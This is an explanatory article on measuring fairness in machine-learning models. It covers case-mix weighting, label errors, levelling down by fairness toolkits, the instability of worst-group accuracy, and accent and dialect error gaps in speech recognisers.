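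None of the four conditions guarantees equal accuracy, even for the best possible predictor. An auditor who insists on accuracy parity may therefore reject a model that nobody could improve. Sufficiency is a safer requirement for a good model, but bad models can meet it too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a reversed score, which gives the people at highest risk the lowest scores. If each original score corresponded to the same risk in every group, each reversed score does too.

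### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted evaluation, which controls for differences in the mix of cases. With 1,000 dogs of each breed in the invented example, it works like this:

1. Choose what to control for, such as the kind of X-ray.
2. For each kind, calculate the probability that a dog with such an X-ray belongs to breed two. This is 500 out of 1,400 (36%) for clear X-rays and 500 out of 600 (83%) for ambiguous ones.
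3. Calculate the program's error rate on all 2,000 dogs, using these probabilities as weights. Clear and ambiguous X-rays now count equally, as they do in breed two, so the weighted error rate is 30%.
4. Subtract this from breed two's own error rate, which is also 30%.

The result is zero, so the kind of X-ray explains the whole difference. Without weights, the error rate for all the dogs is 22%, and breed two looks eight points worse. The weights always lie between 0 and 1, so a few unusual dogs can't dominate the result, as they can in methods that divide by a small probability.

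The evaluator can control for the inputs, the true outcome or the model's score, and each choice tests a different explanation for the gap. If the model doesn't use group membership, controlling for the inputs removes the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the outcome removes it under label shift. Controlling for the score tests whether the model meets sufficiency.

Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, training each model on 50,000 cases and testing it on 20,000. The results largely matched the theory. They then used California census survey records to predict public health insurance coverage and income. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the model's predictions for nearly every group, and controlling for the other inputs generally did not explain the gaps. For income, race and ethnicity added less, and the other inputs explained more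 of the gap. Accuracy gaps in the same population can therefore have different explanations for different tasks.

For bulldogs, controlling for the whole X-ray would probably be useless. Their anatomy is distinctive, so a program could probably recognise the breed from the image. The weights would then be close to 1 for bulldogs and close to 0 for other dogs. The evaluator would in effect be comparing bulldogs with themselves, so the difference would be about zero however badly the program did. Pfohl and colleagues note that when the inputs reveal the group, controlling for them is enough to explain a difference in any performance metric.

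### What matching can hide

A matched comparison can miss a fault in the model because it can show that the errors are concentrated in ambiguous X-rays, but not whether the program could have avoided them. Suppose a specialist would misread only 10% of the ambiguous X-rays, while the program misreads half because its developers collected too few of them. The program's error rates are still 14% and 30%, and the gap still disappears once the evaluator matches the X-rays. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

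The mix of cases may also result from an injustice. Petersen and colleagues note that clinics may examine patients from some groups with different equipment or at a different stage of disease. If a poor district has blurrier X-rays because its hospital has an old machine, an evaluator who compares only equally blurry X-rays will find no gap. The district's patients will still get worse readings because of the old machine, and they could fairly complain about that.

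In 1955 the Duke Power Company in the US began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the rule had little to do with the work and was unlawful. Jung and colleagues use the case to explain why a statistician testing for discrimination there should not control for diplomas, because comparing only employees with the same education would hide the effect of the rule. Controlling for neighbourhood would likewise hide redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods.

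Jung and colleagues also measured how much the choice of controls can matter, using 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. When they compared people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, racial differences in who got searched were substantially larger than when they controlled for every recorded detail of the stop.

However, leaving out a relevant variable can create a false gap. A bank may look discriminatory because the data omit applicants' payment histories, and a speech recogniser may seem to fail on a dialect because the recordings of it were noisier. Statistics alone can't determine which variables to control for, so the evaluator has to decide which differences are a legitimate part of the task. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) concludes from decades of experiments on discrimination that careful controls make it easier to attribute an outcome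 to race or sex, but that it is dangerous to count only the disparities that remain after those controls as discrimination.

### When the labels or the sample are wrong

All of these methods depend on the test labels. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines bias as a difference in performance between groups. It reports that programs trained on three chest X-ray datasets were more likely to call ill patients healthy if they belonged to historically underserved groups.

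Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the test could not support this conclusion. If doctors had missed disease more often in those groups, the same mistakes would appear in the training and test labels, and an accurate model could show a gap that an unfair one did not. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill and doctors recorded 25 of them as healthy. Judged against those labels, a model that recognises all 100 will appear to make 25 mistakes, while one that copies the doctors will appear to make none.

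The remedy also depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that engineers can often correct for differences in age or in how common a disease is by reweighting the data or adjusting the program's cut-offs. If the labels are systematically wrong, experts may have to relabel the images. Bernhardt and colleagues showed only that nobody could tell from that test whether the programs were fair.

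Biased labels reduce a model's accuracy more when the model can tell the groups apart. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained models on these labels and tested them with correct ones. When the group was hard to identify from the images, the models did not become significantly less accurate, because they could learn the right pattern from the other group. The easier the group was to identify, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. Similarly, if vets often misdiagnose bulldogs, a program trained on their diagnoses may learn to do the same if it can recognise a bulldog.

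Even random mistakes in the labels can create a gap. If a program is right about 95% of two groups, but 10% of the labels for one group are wrong at random, its measured accuracy for that group will be

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 86\%$$

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) found that label errors in training or test data distort several disparity measures, particularly for minority groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) concludes that fairness researchers pay too much attention to underrepresentation and that other data problems can matter more.

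A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Petersen and colleagues cite a commercial program that used patients' past healthcare costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Access to care differed between racial groups, so the relationship between cost and need differed too. Even the best possible predictor of cost would have been a biased guide to who needed help.

The way a sample was collected can also mislead an evaluator. Suppose owners have bulldogs X-rayed only when they seem ill but bring other dogs in for routine checks. A program may then estimate risk accurately for the dogs in the dataset but inaccurately for bulldogs in general. Pfohl and colleagues show that when both the outcome and the group affect who enters the data, even the best model of those data may be miscalibrated in the wider population. An evaluator can't detect this from the same data without knowing how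 the cases were selected.

### What a raw gap can establish

If the labels and the sample are sound, a raw gap shows that the program is wrong more often for one group than another. A vet deciding whether to trust the program on a bulldog needs this raw figure. Matching the groups on image clarity would make it less useful, because the vet can't replace the dog's X-ray with a clearer one.

The most direct evidence that a model could do better is a reader who is more accurate with the same inputs. A raw gap between subgroups doesn't show this. Bayes error is the same for everyone who sees the same inputs, so if the program is wrong about 30% of breed two and a specialist using the same X-rays is wrong about 20%, at least ten points of the program's error are avoidable. The sample has to be large enough to rule out chance, and the right answers should come from a more reliable source, such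 as ultrasound. If the specialist does no better, the program may be close to the Bayes error, or both may be missing something that a better program would find.

An engineer can also look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If more X-rays from the same clinics narrow the gap, variance was part of the cause. If a more flexible model narrows it, bias was probably part of the cause. If neither helps, the engineer has some reason to suspect noise and to look for another measurement.

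Many readers would take "bias" to mean that the developer built a bad model, which an accuracy gap alone can't show. It would be clearer to report that the program is wrong on 14% of one breed's X-rays and 30% of the other's, and to give a specialist's error rates on the same X-rays.

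## Whether fairness and robustness scores favour the same model

A developer usually trains several versions of a program and has to choose one to release. Suppose three versions read dogs' X-rays, 90% of which come from common breeds and 10% from rare ones.

| Model | Accuracy, common breeds | Accuracy, rare breeds | Average accuracy | Gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 80% | 94.4% | 16 points | 80% |
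| B | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 0 points | 80% |
| C | 95% | 86% | 94.1% | 9 points | 86% |

A developer who wants the highest average accuracy will release A, one who wants accuracy parity will release B, and one who wants the highest worst-group accuracy will release C.

Hardly anyone who saw the whole table would choose B, because it is no better than A on rare breeds and much worse on common ones. It makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 X-rays, while A makes 56. If the program gives only yes-or-no answers, the developer could turn A into B by reversing a random 17% or so of its answers on common breeds. Closing the gap this way is levelling down, and a score that measures only the gap ranks B above C, even though C is a real improvement. Worst-group accuracy neither rewards nor penalises levelling down, since A and B both score 80%, so a developer who relies on it needs another score to break ties.

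Choosing between A and C is harder. Per 1,000 X-rays, C makes nine more mistakes than A on common breeds and six fewer on rare ones. The better choice depends partly on how much harm each mistake does, which none of these scores measures.

### How fairness software levels down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods for making programs fairer routinely level down. They object when a method lowers performance for the better-served group only to shrink the gap, without helping anyone else.

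Their main example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan, so the developer moves Black patients with borderline scores from "low risk" to "high risk". The program now catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Eventually there are too many false alarms, and the developer has to stop before the gap is closed. The developer can then close the rest of the gap only by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The program then passes the fairness test, but it misses more cancers among white patients and no Black patient is better off.

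Software levels down because most group fairness metrics require equality but don't set its level. A program can satisfy equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that concerns people who are ill, by detecting 90% of the cancers in both groups or 50% in both. The software searches for the most accurate program that satisfies the metric, and levelling down often reduces accuracy the least.

Suppose the program's probabilities are correct. Moving a Black patient with a 20% chance of cancer to "high risk" lowers the chance that the program is right from 80% to 20%, a loss of 0.6 correct answers on average. Moving a white patient with a 55% chance of cancer to "low risk" loses only 0.1. Relabelling the white patient therefore narrows the gap and loses less accuracy, even though that patient probably has cancer. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and others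 that, for a well-calibrated program, the most accurate way to achieve equality is to help the worse-off group and harm the better-off one at the same time.

To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular free toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On census income records, Fairlearn closed the gap under each of three fairness metrics partly by lowering the better-placed group's figure. A method from the IBM toolkit did the same on German credit records. The usual reports would not have shown this, because they include the difference between the groups but not each group's figure.

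Two toolkits are a small sample. For one of the metrics, demographic parity, the figure that falls is the share of people who get a "yes", and whether a lower share harms anyone depends on what a "yes" brings. But the explanation applies beyond these examples, whenever a developer maximises accuracy subject to equality between groups and the program can treat the groups differently.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would keep the gap as a warning sign but replace it as a target with a minimum that every group must reach, such as a share of cancers the program has to catch. In the X-ray example, a minimum accuracy of 85% would rule out A and B and leave C. Minimums also have a drawback. Raising the worse-served group's detection rate to the better-served group's level usually produces more false alarms, and so lower accuracy, than bringing both groups to a rate in between.

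### When every group gets worse

In the cancer example, Black patients at least gain from the first set of changes. Image classifiers can do worse than that. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that many fairness methods for image classifiers reduced accuracy for every group, including the one they were supposed to help. (Chris Russell co-wrote both papers.)

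In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on photographs of celebrities and added a penalty for unequal true positive rates (the share of actual positives that a classifier finds) between men and women. As they strengthened the penalty, the difference between the sexes shrank, but overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy both fell. The gap narrowed because the better-served groups lost more than the worse-served ones.

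Their explanation uses the same division of error into noise, bias and variance as Chen and colleagues. A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its bias is close to zero. These datasets also give each photograph a single label, which the method treats as correct, so the noise is zero too. That leaves

$$\text{gap} \approx |V_0 - V_1|$$

where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the variances for the two groups. This gap appears only on new photographs, so a penalty calculated from the training photographs has almost nothing to correct. Group DRO without strong regularisation met the same obstacle.

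The penalty still made the classifiers look fairer, but almost anything that damages a classifier can narrow the gap, because a program that answers at random has the same true positive rate in every group. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the penalty may simply have added noise to the training. Papers on fairness methods often report a fall in overall accuracy and a smaller gap. These results could mean that every group lost accuracy, although readers take them to mean that one group lost accuracy so that another could gain.

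Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting worst-group accuracy. They advise against using the worst group's true positive rate alone, since a program that always predicts "yes" would score 100%. To reduce the variance for the worst-served group, they used an image generator to make altered photographs of its members and added these to the training data. They used photographs held back from training to decide which group needed more. Of the methods they tested, only this one improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

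### Whether equality can justify the loss

Some philosophers would still see something good in model B. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that imposing equality seems unreasonable when it leaves every group worse off, especially if the groups themselves refuse it, but notes that Cohen and Temkin defend equality even at the cost of levelling down. They mean equality in circumstances that people did not choose, and they are describing what justice is before it is weighed against other values. Someone who accepts their view could therefore think B more just than A in one respect and still refuse to release B because it makes so many more mistakes.

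Equality has a more practical justification when a program helps to distribute something scarce. Suppose 100 strong applicants from each of two groups compete for 60 scholarships. A program recommends 90 of the strong applicants in one group, 60 in the other and no weak applicants, and the college draws lots among those 150. On average, the first group gets 36 scholarships and the second gets 24. If the developer makes the program worse at judging the first group, so that it recommends only 60 strong applicants there too, each group gets an average of 30.

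Judged by accuracy alone, this is levelling down, because the program became less accurate for one group and no more accurate for the other. But strong applicants in the second group gained, and every scholarship still went to someone who deserved one. Mittelstadt and colleagues could accept this, since they object only to losses that don't help the other group. They could add that the developer would have got the same 30–30 split, without wronging anyone, by recognising 90 strong applicants in each group. Levelling down is at best a second choice here, to be used only when the developer can't improve the program for the second group.

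If a program that reads dogs' X-rays misreads more Labradors' X-rays, no bulldog gets a better diagnosis as a result. An evaluator who wants to defend a smaller accuracy gap for its own sake therefore has to know what happens after the prediction, and in particular whether one group's loss becomes another group's gain.

### Where the scores agree

Models like B may be rare among the models that developers compare. Pan and colleagues, who studied mixes of training data, also found that their models with higher balanced accuracy (the average of the groups' accuracies, with each group weighted equally) tended to have higher worst-group accuracy and smaller gaps.

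They also used balanced accuracy to decide which kinds of example to add to the training data, starting from three different mixes on each of four datasets. In all 12 cases, worst-group accuracy was higher than when they moved towards equal numbers from every group. In another test, they aimed directly at worst-group accuracy and got 84.3%, compared with 83.9% when they aimed at balanced accuracy, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

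Balanced and worst-group accuracy agree partly because balanced accuracy includes the worst group's accuracy. With four groups, the worst group counts for a quarter of the balanced score, so a four-point improvement in that group raises the score by one point if nothing else changes. The main comparison also varied the training data and did not penalise gaps, so it was unlikely to produce a model like B in the X-ray example. In that example, balanced accuracy is 88% for A, 80% for B and 90.5% for C, so balanced and worst-group accuracy both favour C, while the gap favours B. Pan and colleagues say that a general theoretical link between balanced and worst-group accuracy is still missing.

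Some disagreement between scores comes from testing on the wrong mix of cases. Model A has a higher average than C only because rare breeds make up 10% of the X-rays. If their share rose above one in seven, C would have the higher average. A clinic that sees many rare breeds could therefore prefer C on accuracy alone.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show how unrepresentative training data can distort estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making a program fairer. If the data contain the groups in different proportions from the population the program will serve, a fairness method may appear to improve accuracy only because it gives the underrepresented group a weight closer to the proper one. They recommend correcting the proportions before measuring the loss in accuracy.

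The obvious correction is to weight each group by its share of the population. If the minority sample is small, however, this makes the program depend heavily on a few people. Asiaee and Aryan derive a compromise, in which the minority's weight in training is

$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{target}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{train}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is the minority's share of the population, $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is its share of the training data, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the minority sample is small or the groups are alike. In one artificial test, the minority made up 10% of the training data and 50% of the population, and the best weight was about 30%.

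They then trained models to predict income from 1,000 census records, of which only 5% were women's, and tested them on equal numbers of women and men. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 74.8%. Adding a penalty for violating demographic parity raised it to 76.2%, so the penalty seemed to improve accuracy by 1.4 points. But correcting the proportions of women and men without any fairness penalty gave 77.5%, which is 1.3 points higher than the result with the penalty.

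The principle is sound, but the size of this effect is doubtful. In a harsher test in the same paper, women made up only 1% of 1,000 training records, yet ordinary training reached 82.3%. That is hard to reconcile with 74.8% under milder conditions. With women at 10% of the training data, the fairness penalty never appeared to help, and after correction it lowered performance by 4.6 points. Asiaee and Aryan also measured fairness by demographic parity, so their figures don't show how much performance is lost by closing an accuracy gap.

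### The groups to use for the repair

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that the natural fix for a gap between men and women, treating them differently in training, can fail or even make matters worse.

The starting point was a real case, in which a program for reading chest X-rays did better on one sex than the other. Rebalancing the training data by sex didn't help. Later work found that men and women in the data differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which the program was using as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the program did equally well on both sexes.

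Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with the same structure. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on an X-ray, with pacemakers as a misleading clue. In the training data, pacemakers and fluid were either both present or both absent for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, pacemakers were unrelated to fluid. The other datasets used handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments.

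Alloula and colleagues then trained 306 models, using four methods that need group labels. Two, group DRO and resampling, change how much each group counts in training. The other two change the model itself, for example by giving each group its own final layer. For each method, they divided the data into groups in different ways. This table gives average results for group DRO and resampling. Accuracy and gap always refer to the groups with the visible disparity, such as men and women.

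| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse-served group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Visible groups, such as sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Misleading clue and correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Misleading clue, correct answer and visible group | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Dividing the data by sex or its equivalent was no better than dividing it at random. The small differences between the first three rows could be due to chance, since accuracy varied by about two points from run to run. But across all the methods and datasets, using the visible groups gave a lower AUC than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments, by as much as 0.14.

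In the X-ray data, the presence or absence of a pacemaker correctly indicates whether there is fluid for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. However the engineer weights the two sexes, it stays correct for at least 80% of the training data, so the program keeps relying on it. If the engineer instead gives equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and fluid, the pacemaker no longer helps predict fluid, and the program has to use the lungs themselves.

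This supports the engineering view, since the best way to reduce the gap between men and women was to remove a misleading clue that had nothing directly to do with sex. The comparison by sex is still useful, because without it perhaps nobody would have looked for the clue. Alloula and colleagues also recommend judging the result on the groups that matter to the evaluator.

Their experiments covered only gaps caused by misleading clues, and they knew the clue in advance because they had added it themselves. An engineer working on a real program usually doesn't know it. Still, Group DRO and resampling worked nearly as well when up to 10% of the group labels were wrong, and splitting the groups more finely made little difference.

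### The worst of many small groups

Fine divisions cause more trouble when an evaluator scores a program than when an engineer trains it. Suppose a program is right about exactly 90% of cases in each of 50 breeds, and an evaluator tests it on 20 X-rays per breed. For any one breed, the chance of five or more mistakes, and so of a score of 75% or lower, is 4.3%. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 50 breeds is

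$$1-(1-0.043)^{50} \approx 0.89$$

So about nine times in ten, at least one breed will score 75% or lower. Another will almost certainly score 100%, so the evaluator will usually report a gap of 25 points or more, although the program is equally good on all breeds. With 200 X-rays per breed, a score as low as 75% would practically never occur.

The same problem can lead a developer to release the wrong model. Suppose a rival program is right about 88% of cases in every breed, and the two programs' mistakes are independent. On this test, worst-group accuracy would favour the better program about 54% of the time and the worse one 18% of the time, with a tie otherwise. Average accuracy over all 1,000 X-rays would identify the better program about 92% of the time. Worst-group accuracy may be the right goal, but it is a poor way to choose between programs when the groups are this small.

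Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (*Stylized Meta-Album*, 2025) encountered this problem in a collection of images they built partly for fairness research. They took 12 sets of photographs, of subjects such as birds, dogs, plants and aeroplanes, and used software to redraw each photograph in 20 styles, including clouds, autumn leaves and Chinese art. A group is a combination of subject and style, such as dark-eyed juncos in the style of clouds. In training, each kind of bird appears mostly in one style, so a program may learn to recognise the style instead of the bird.

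Mussard and colleagues call this a test of "group fairness" and use style "as a proxy for sensitive attributes" such as race or gender. They do so because real data on such attributes are hard to obtain and raise privacy problems, whereas researchers can vary styles freely. They acknowledge that style doesn't capture the complexity of race or gender, and they state in their documentation that the dataset does not relate to people. When they report that a method is fairer, the direct evidence is that it did better on uncommon combinations of subject and style. This is a result about robustness, and it may or may not carry over to people.

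The number of groups in their tests ranged from four to 144. On some of the smaller datasets, worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero as the groups multiplied, even though overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Mussard and colleagues explain part of this with a formula. If $n$ groups all have the same expected score $\mu$, and chance spreads the scores with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the worst score will on average be roughly

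$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

For the 50 breeds, $\sigma$ is 6.7 points, so the formula gives about 71%. The exact figure is about 73%.

They also report that greater diversity improves fairness. Their evidence is that, with 144 groups, ordinary training did about as well as other methods that don't use group labels. But they observe elsewhere that methods are hard to tell apart when worst-group scores are very low, which may be why these methods looked equal.

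To remedy this, they average the accuracy of the $M$ worst groups. They chose the training settings using this average, with $M = 3$, and then measured the chosen model's ordinary worst-group accuracy on separate test images. The table gives the results with 64 groups for a method that trains on equal numbers of images from each group.

| Images | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Settings chosen by the worst group | Settings chosen by the three worst groups |
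|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing a model by its accuracy on the three worst groups gave the best result on every dataset except dogs, where it was half a point behind. Its improvement over choosing by the single worst group was well outside the margin of error only for birds and plants. On four of the six datasets, choosing by average accuracy led to better worst-group accuracy than choosing by worst-group accuracy itself. With only 16 groups, choosing by the three worst was best on just two datasets, so this method seems useful mainly when there are many groups.

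Averaging the scores of the three worst groups makes the result steadier but doesn't remove the distortion. In the example with 50 equally well-served breeds, the three lowest scores would still average about 76%. An evaluator has to test the program on new X-rays of those three breeds to find out how well it really does on them.

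## Dialect gaps in speech recognition and language models

Engineers can describe a speech recogniser's extra mistakes on African American English as long-tail errors, because the dialect may be rare in the training data. Someone who reserves "bias" for wrongs to people can also call them bias, because speakers of the dialect already face discrimination at school, at work and in court. Dialect is therefore a good case for testing whether the choice of description matters.

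In the best-known measurement, from 2020, Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews with Black and white Americans through five commercial speech recognisers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now out of date, but error rates were still 28.5% or more in the 2026 study of conversational African American English mentioned earlier. The two studies used different recordings, so comparing them can't show whether the problem has shrunk.

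### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Many developers train ever larger models on ever more recordings, hoping that this will also shrink accent gaps. Metzger and colleagues tested whether it does, using the 16 systems mentioned earlier, which date from 2021 to 2025. They used eight datasets from four collections of recordings, none of which the developers had used in their own tests. The average gaps ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

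The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. One contains sentences read by people who learned English as a second language. The system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had an error rate 10 points higher on it than on standard American English. The other dataset contains accents from the British Isles. Its gap between Irish and southern British English narrowed overall but grew with each of the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was about the same as the average for the whole period. With only 16 systems, though, a slow narrowing of the gap in the other six datasets could easily have gone undetected.

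Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks, where a later system did worse than an earlier one. On short sentences from a hearing test, the average setback was 2.7 points for speakers of standard American English and 14.1 points for people whose first language is Nkore, a language spoken in Uganda. The largest setback was 65 points, between a version of OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS.

These figures are less alarming than they look. MMS came from a different company and was meant to cover more than a thousand languages, so it was not an update that made Whisper's users worse off. The larger setbacks also partly reflect higher starting error rates. If every error rate doubles, a rate of 3% rises by 3 percentage points and a rate of 15% rises by 15.

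The setbacks may also happen because developers rarely look for them. In the technical reports for these systems, only 12 of 61 tests considered accent, and the reports for three systems had no such test. A developer would probably notice if a system got worse on standard American English, but might not notice the same problem with Nkore-accented English. Testing more accents doesn't guarantee success, however. NVIDIA's developers considered accent in three of their nine tests of Canary, but its error rate on Nkore-accented speech was still 10.1 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper.

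High scores on popular benchmarks are weak evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar speech. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the voice company Hume AI, checked 11 recognisers for signs of having memorised benchmark recordings. One check silenced names and numbers in the audio to see whether a system would still transcribe them. Most systems failed at least one check.

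Scale alone has therefore not reliably closed accent gaps. But the 16 systems differed in much more than size, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a larger version of the same system were trained. Since most of the accents are second-language ones, the study is also only indirect evidence about native dialects such as African American English.

### What a speech test has to rule out

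A speech recognition system can be less accurate for one group of speakers because more people in that group have a condition that affects their speech. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) imagine a test in which 5% of the men and 1% of the women have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. The system would look worse for men even if it did equally well on men and women with the same state of health.

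Herron and colleagues found a similar problem in Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 people. They ran three recognisers on it, including a version of Whisper. Men seemed to have about twice the error rate of women, and people aged 31 to 45 had a higher error rate than every other age group. The age result was suspicious, because voices change little in middle age. The men were also far more likely than the women to be Black.

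Among groups that matched on every other recorded trait, the differences by age and sex were no longer significant, but the difference by ethnicity was significant. All three systems did worst on Black people whose first language was English. In this case, controlling for other traits strengthened the evidence of a racial gap.

Controlling for differences in wording can hide part of an accuracy gap, as case-mix adjustment can in medicine. Some datasets have everyone read the same passage, which isolates the effect of pronunciation. But a recogniser may also get the grammar of African American English wrong, and a test that uses only standard sentences will miss those errors.

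Race can also be too coarse a category. In the 2020 study, error rates for Black speakers from Rochester, New York, were comparable to those for white speakers. Herron and colleagues suggest measuring features of speech directly, such as how much dialect grammar a person uses.

Many tests also have too few speakers. Ten hours of recordings from three people are still evidence about three people, so an evaluator should calculate an error rate for each speaker and then average those rates. To detect a gap of $\delta$ between two groups, the number of speakers needed in each is roughly

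$$n > \frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The two $z$ terms depend on how confident the evaluator wants to be and how often the test should detect a real gap. For a gap of 10 points, a standard deviation of 15 points, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection, a two-sided test needs

$$\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.15^2}{0.10^2} \approx 35$$

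speakers in each group. A gap of 5 points would need about 141. Recording each person for longer helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the real differences between people. Dividing speakers into finer groups, such as older Black women, makes it harder to find enough of them.

Herron and colleagues' recommendation to exclude outliers is riskier. They removed speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean, reasoning that such extreme results probably reflect something peculiar to the individual. This makes a group's average steadier, but an evaluator who wants to know whom a system fails should report those speakers separately, since they may be the people it serves worst.

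### Accents, laughter and background noise

Many things besides accent make speech harder to recognise. Ayllon and colleagues tested 40 recognisers on accented, emotional, noisy and conversational recordings. The ten best systems had error rates of 4.4–7.0% on native English and 6.6–13.0% on varieties from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines. Their error rates were also 3.3 to 5.1 points higher on excited, joyful speech than on angry or fearful speech. Error rates were highest with background noise such as traffic and chatter, at 12.5–19.5%, compared with 2.6–4.0% with background music.

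The accent figures are imprecise because the test had only ten clips for each of 23 accents. Even if every clip came from a different speaker, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or larger, assuming error rates varied as much as in the earlier calculation. The comparison between native and non-native speakers is more reliable because it combines many accents.

Ayllon and colleagues suspect that the accent gap and the joy gap have a similar cause, since training data probably contain too little of either kind of speech. But they use the word "fairness" only for accents. The size of the gap can't explain this, because ElevenLabs Scribe, the best system overall, did 2.2 points worse on non-native speakers than on native ones, but 3.7 points worse on joyful speech than on angry or fearful speech.

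Recognition errors caused by laughing can happen to anyone and end when the person stops, while those caused by an accent can affect nearly every call a person makes and every device they talk to. Switching to another product may not help, because several developers may use similar training data.

Another difference is how a system's errors affect the speaker. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes research on automatically scored job interviews, in which commercial recognisers transcribed second-language speakers less accurately than native speakers. An employer who reads a garbled answer may conclude that the candidate spoke badly. The paper also cites an argument that people who act on a faulty transcript are more likely to blame the speaker than the software.

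Speech recognition errors can also hurt users in themselves. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that such errors made African American users feel "othered", or treated as outsiders. Errors caused by background noise are unlikely to have that effect.

These differences are good reasons to treat an accent gap as a possible injustice and to fix it before a joy gap of the same size. They don't imply that the accent gap needs a different technical fix.

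Noise can become a question of fairness when it affects some people more than others. Herron and colleagues note that poorer speakers in Fair-speech were more likely to have recording problems. Even the same noise may harm one group more, so Lin, Tsai and colleagues propose a "robustness-as-fairness" test. The evaluator adds the same realistic noise to every group's recordings and then compares the groups in one of two ways:

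$$|R^{\text{noisy}}_g-R^{\text{noisy}}_{g'}| \le \varepsilon$$

$$|(R^{\text{noisy}}_g-R^{\text{quiet}}_g)-(R^{\text{noisy}}_{g'}-R^{\text{quiet}}_{g'})| \le \varepsilon'$$

$R$ is the error rate for group $g$ or $g'$, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are the largest differences the evaluator will accept. The top formula compares error rates in noise, and the bottom one compares how much noise raises them. The two comparisons can give different results. If noise raises one group's error rate from 5% to 20% and another's from 15% to 20%, the groups have equal error rates in noise, but the first group's rate has risen by 15 percentage points and the second's by only 5. A developer who reported only the top comparison could miss that the system serves the second group badly in quiet rooms.

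### Whether robustness treats a dialect as noise

Lin, Tsai and colleagues reviewed more than 400 studies of speech technology and sorted fairness research into three paradigms, which differ in what researchers consider the main source of unfairness.

| Paradigm | Source of unfairness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The training data don't match the people who use the system | A recogniser makes more mistakes on a regional accent |
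| Representation | The system attaches social meanings to voices | A voice generator gives nurses female voices by default |
| Governance | Some people have more power than others over the technology | A company trains on a community's recordings without its consent |

In this scheme, robustness is one way of studying fairness, so an engineer who closes an accent gap is working on fairness even without calling it that. Lin, Tsai and colleagues object that robustness research has usually treated differences between groups as noise to remove, when those differences may be a meaningful part of who people are.

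The objection is fairly weak for pronunciation. Two people who say the same sentence in different accents usually want the same transcript, so a recogniser that ignores the difference is working correctly.

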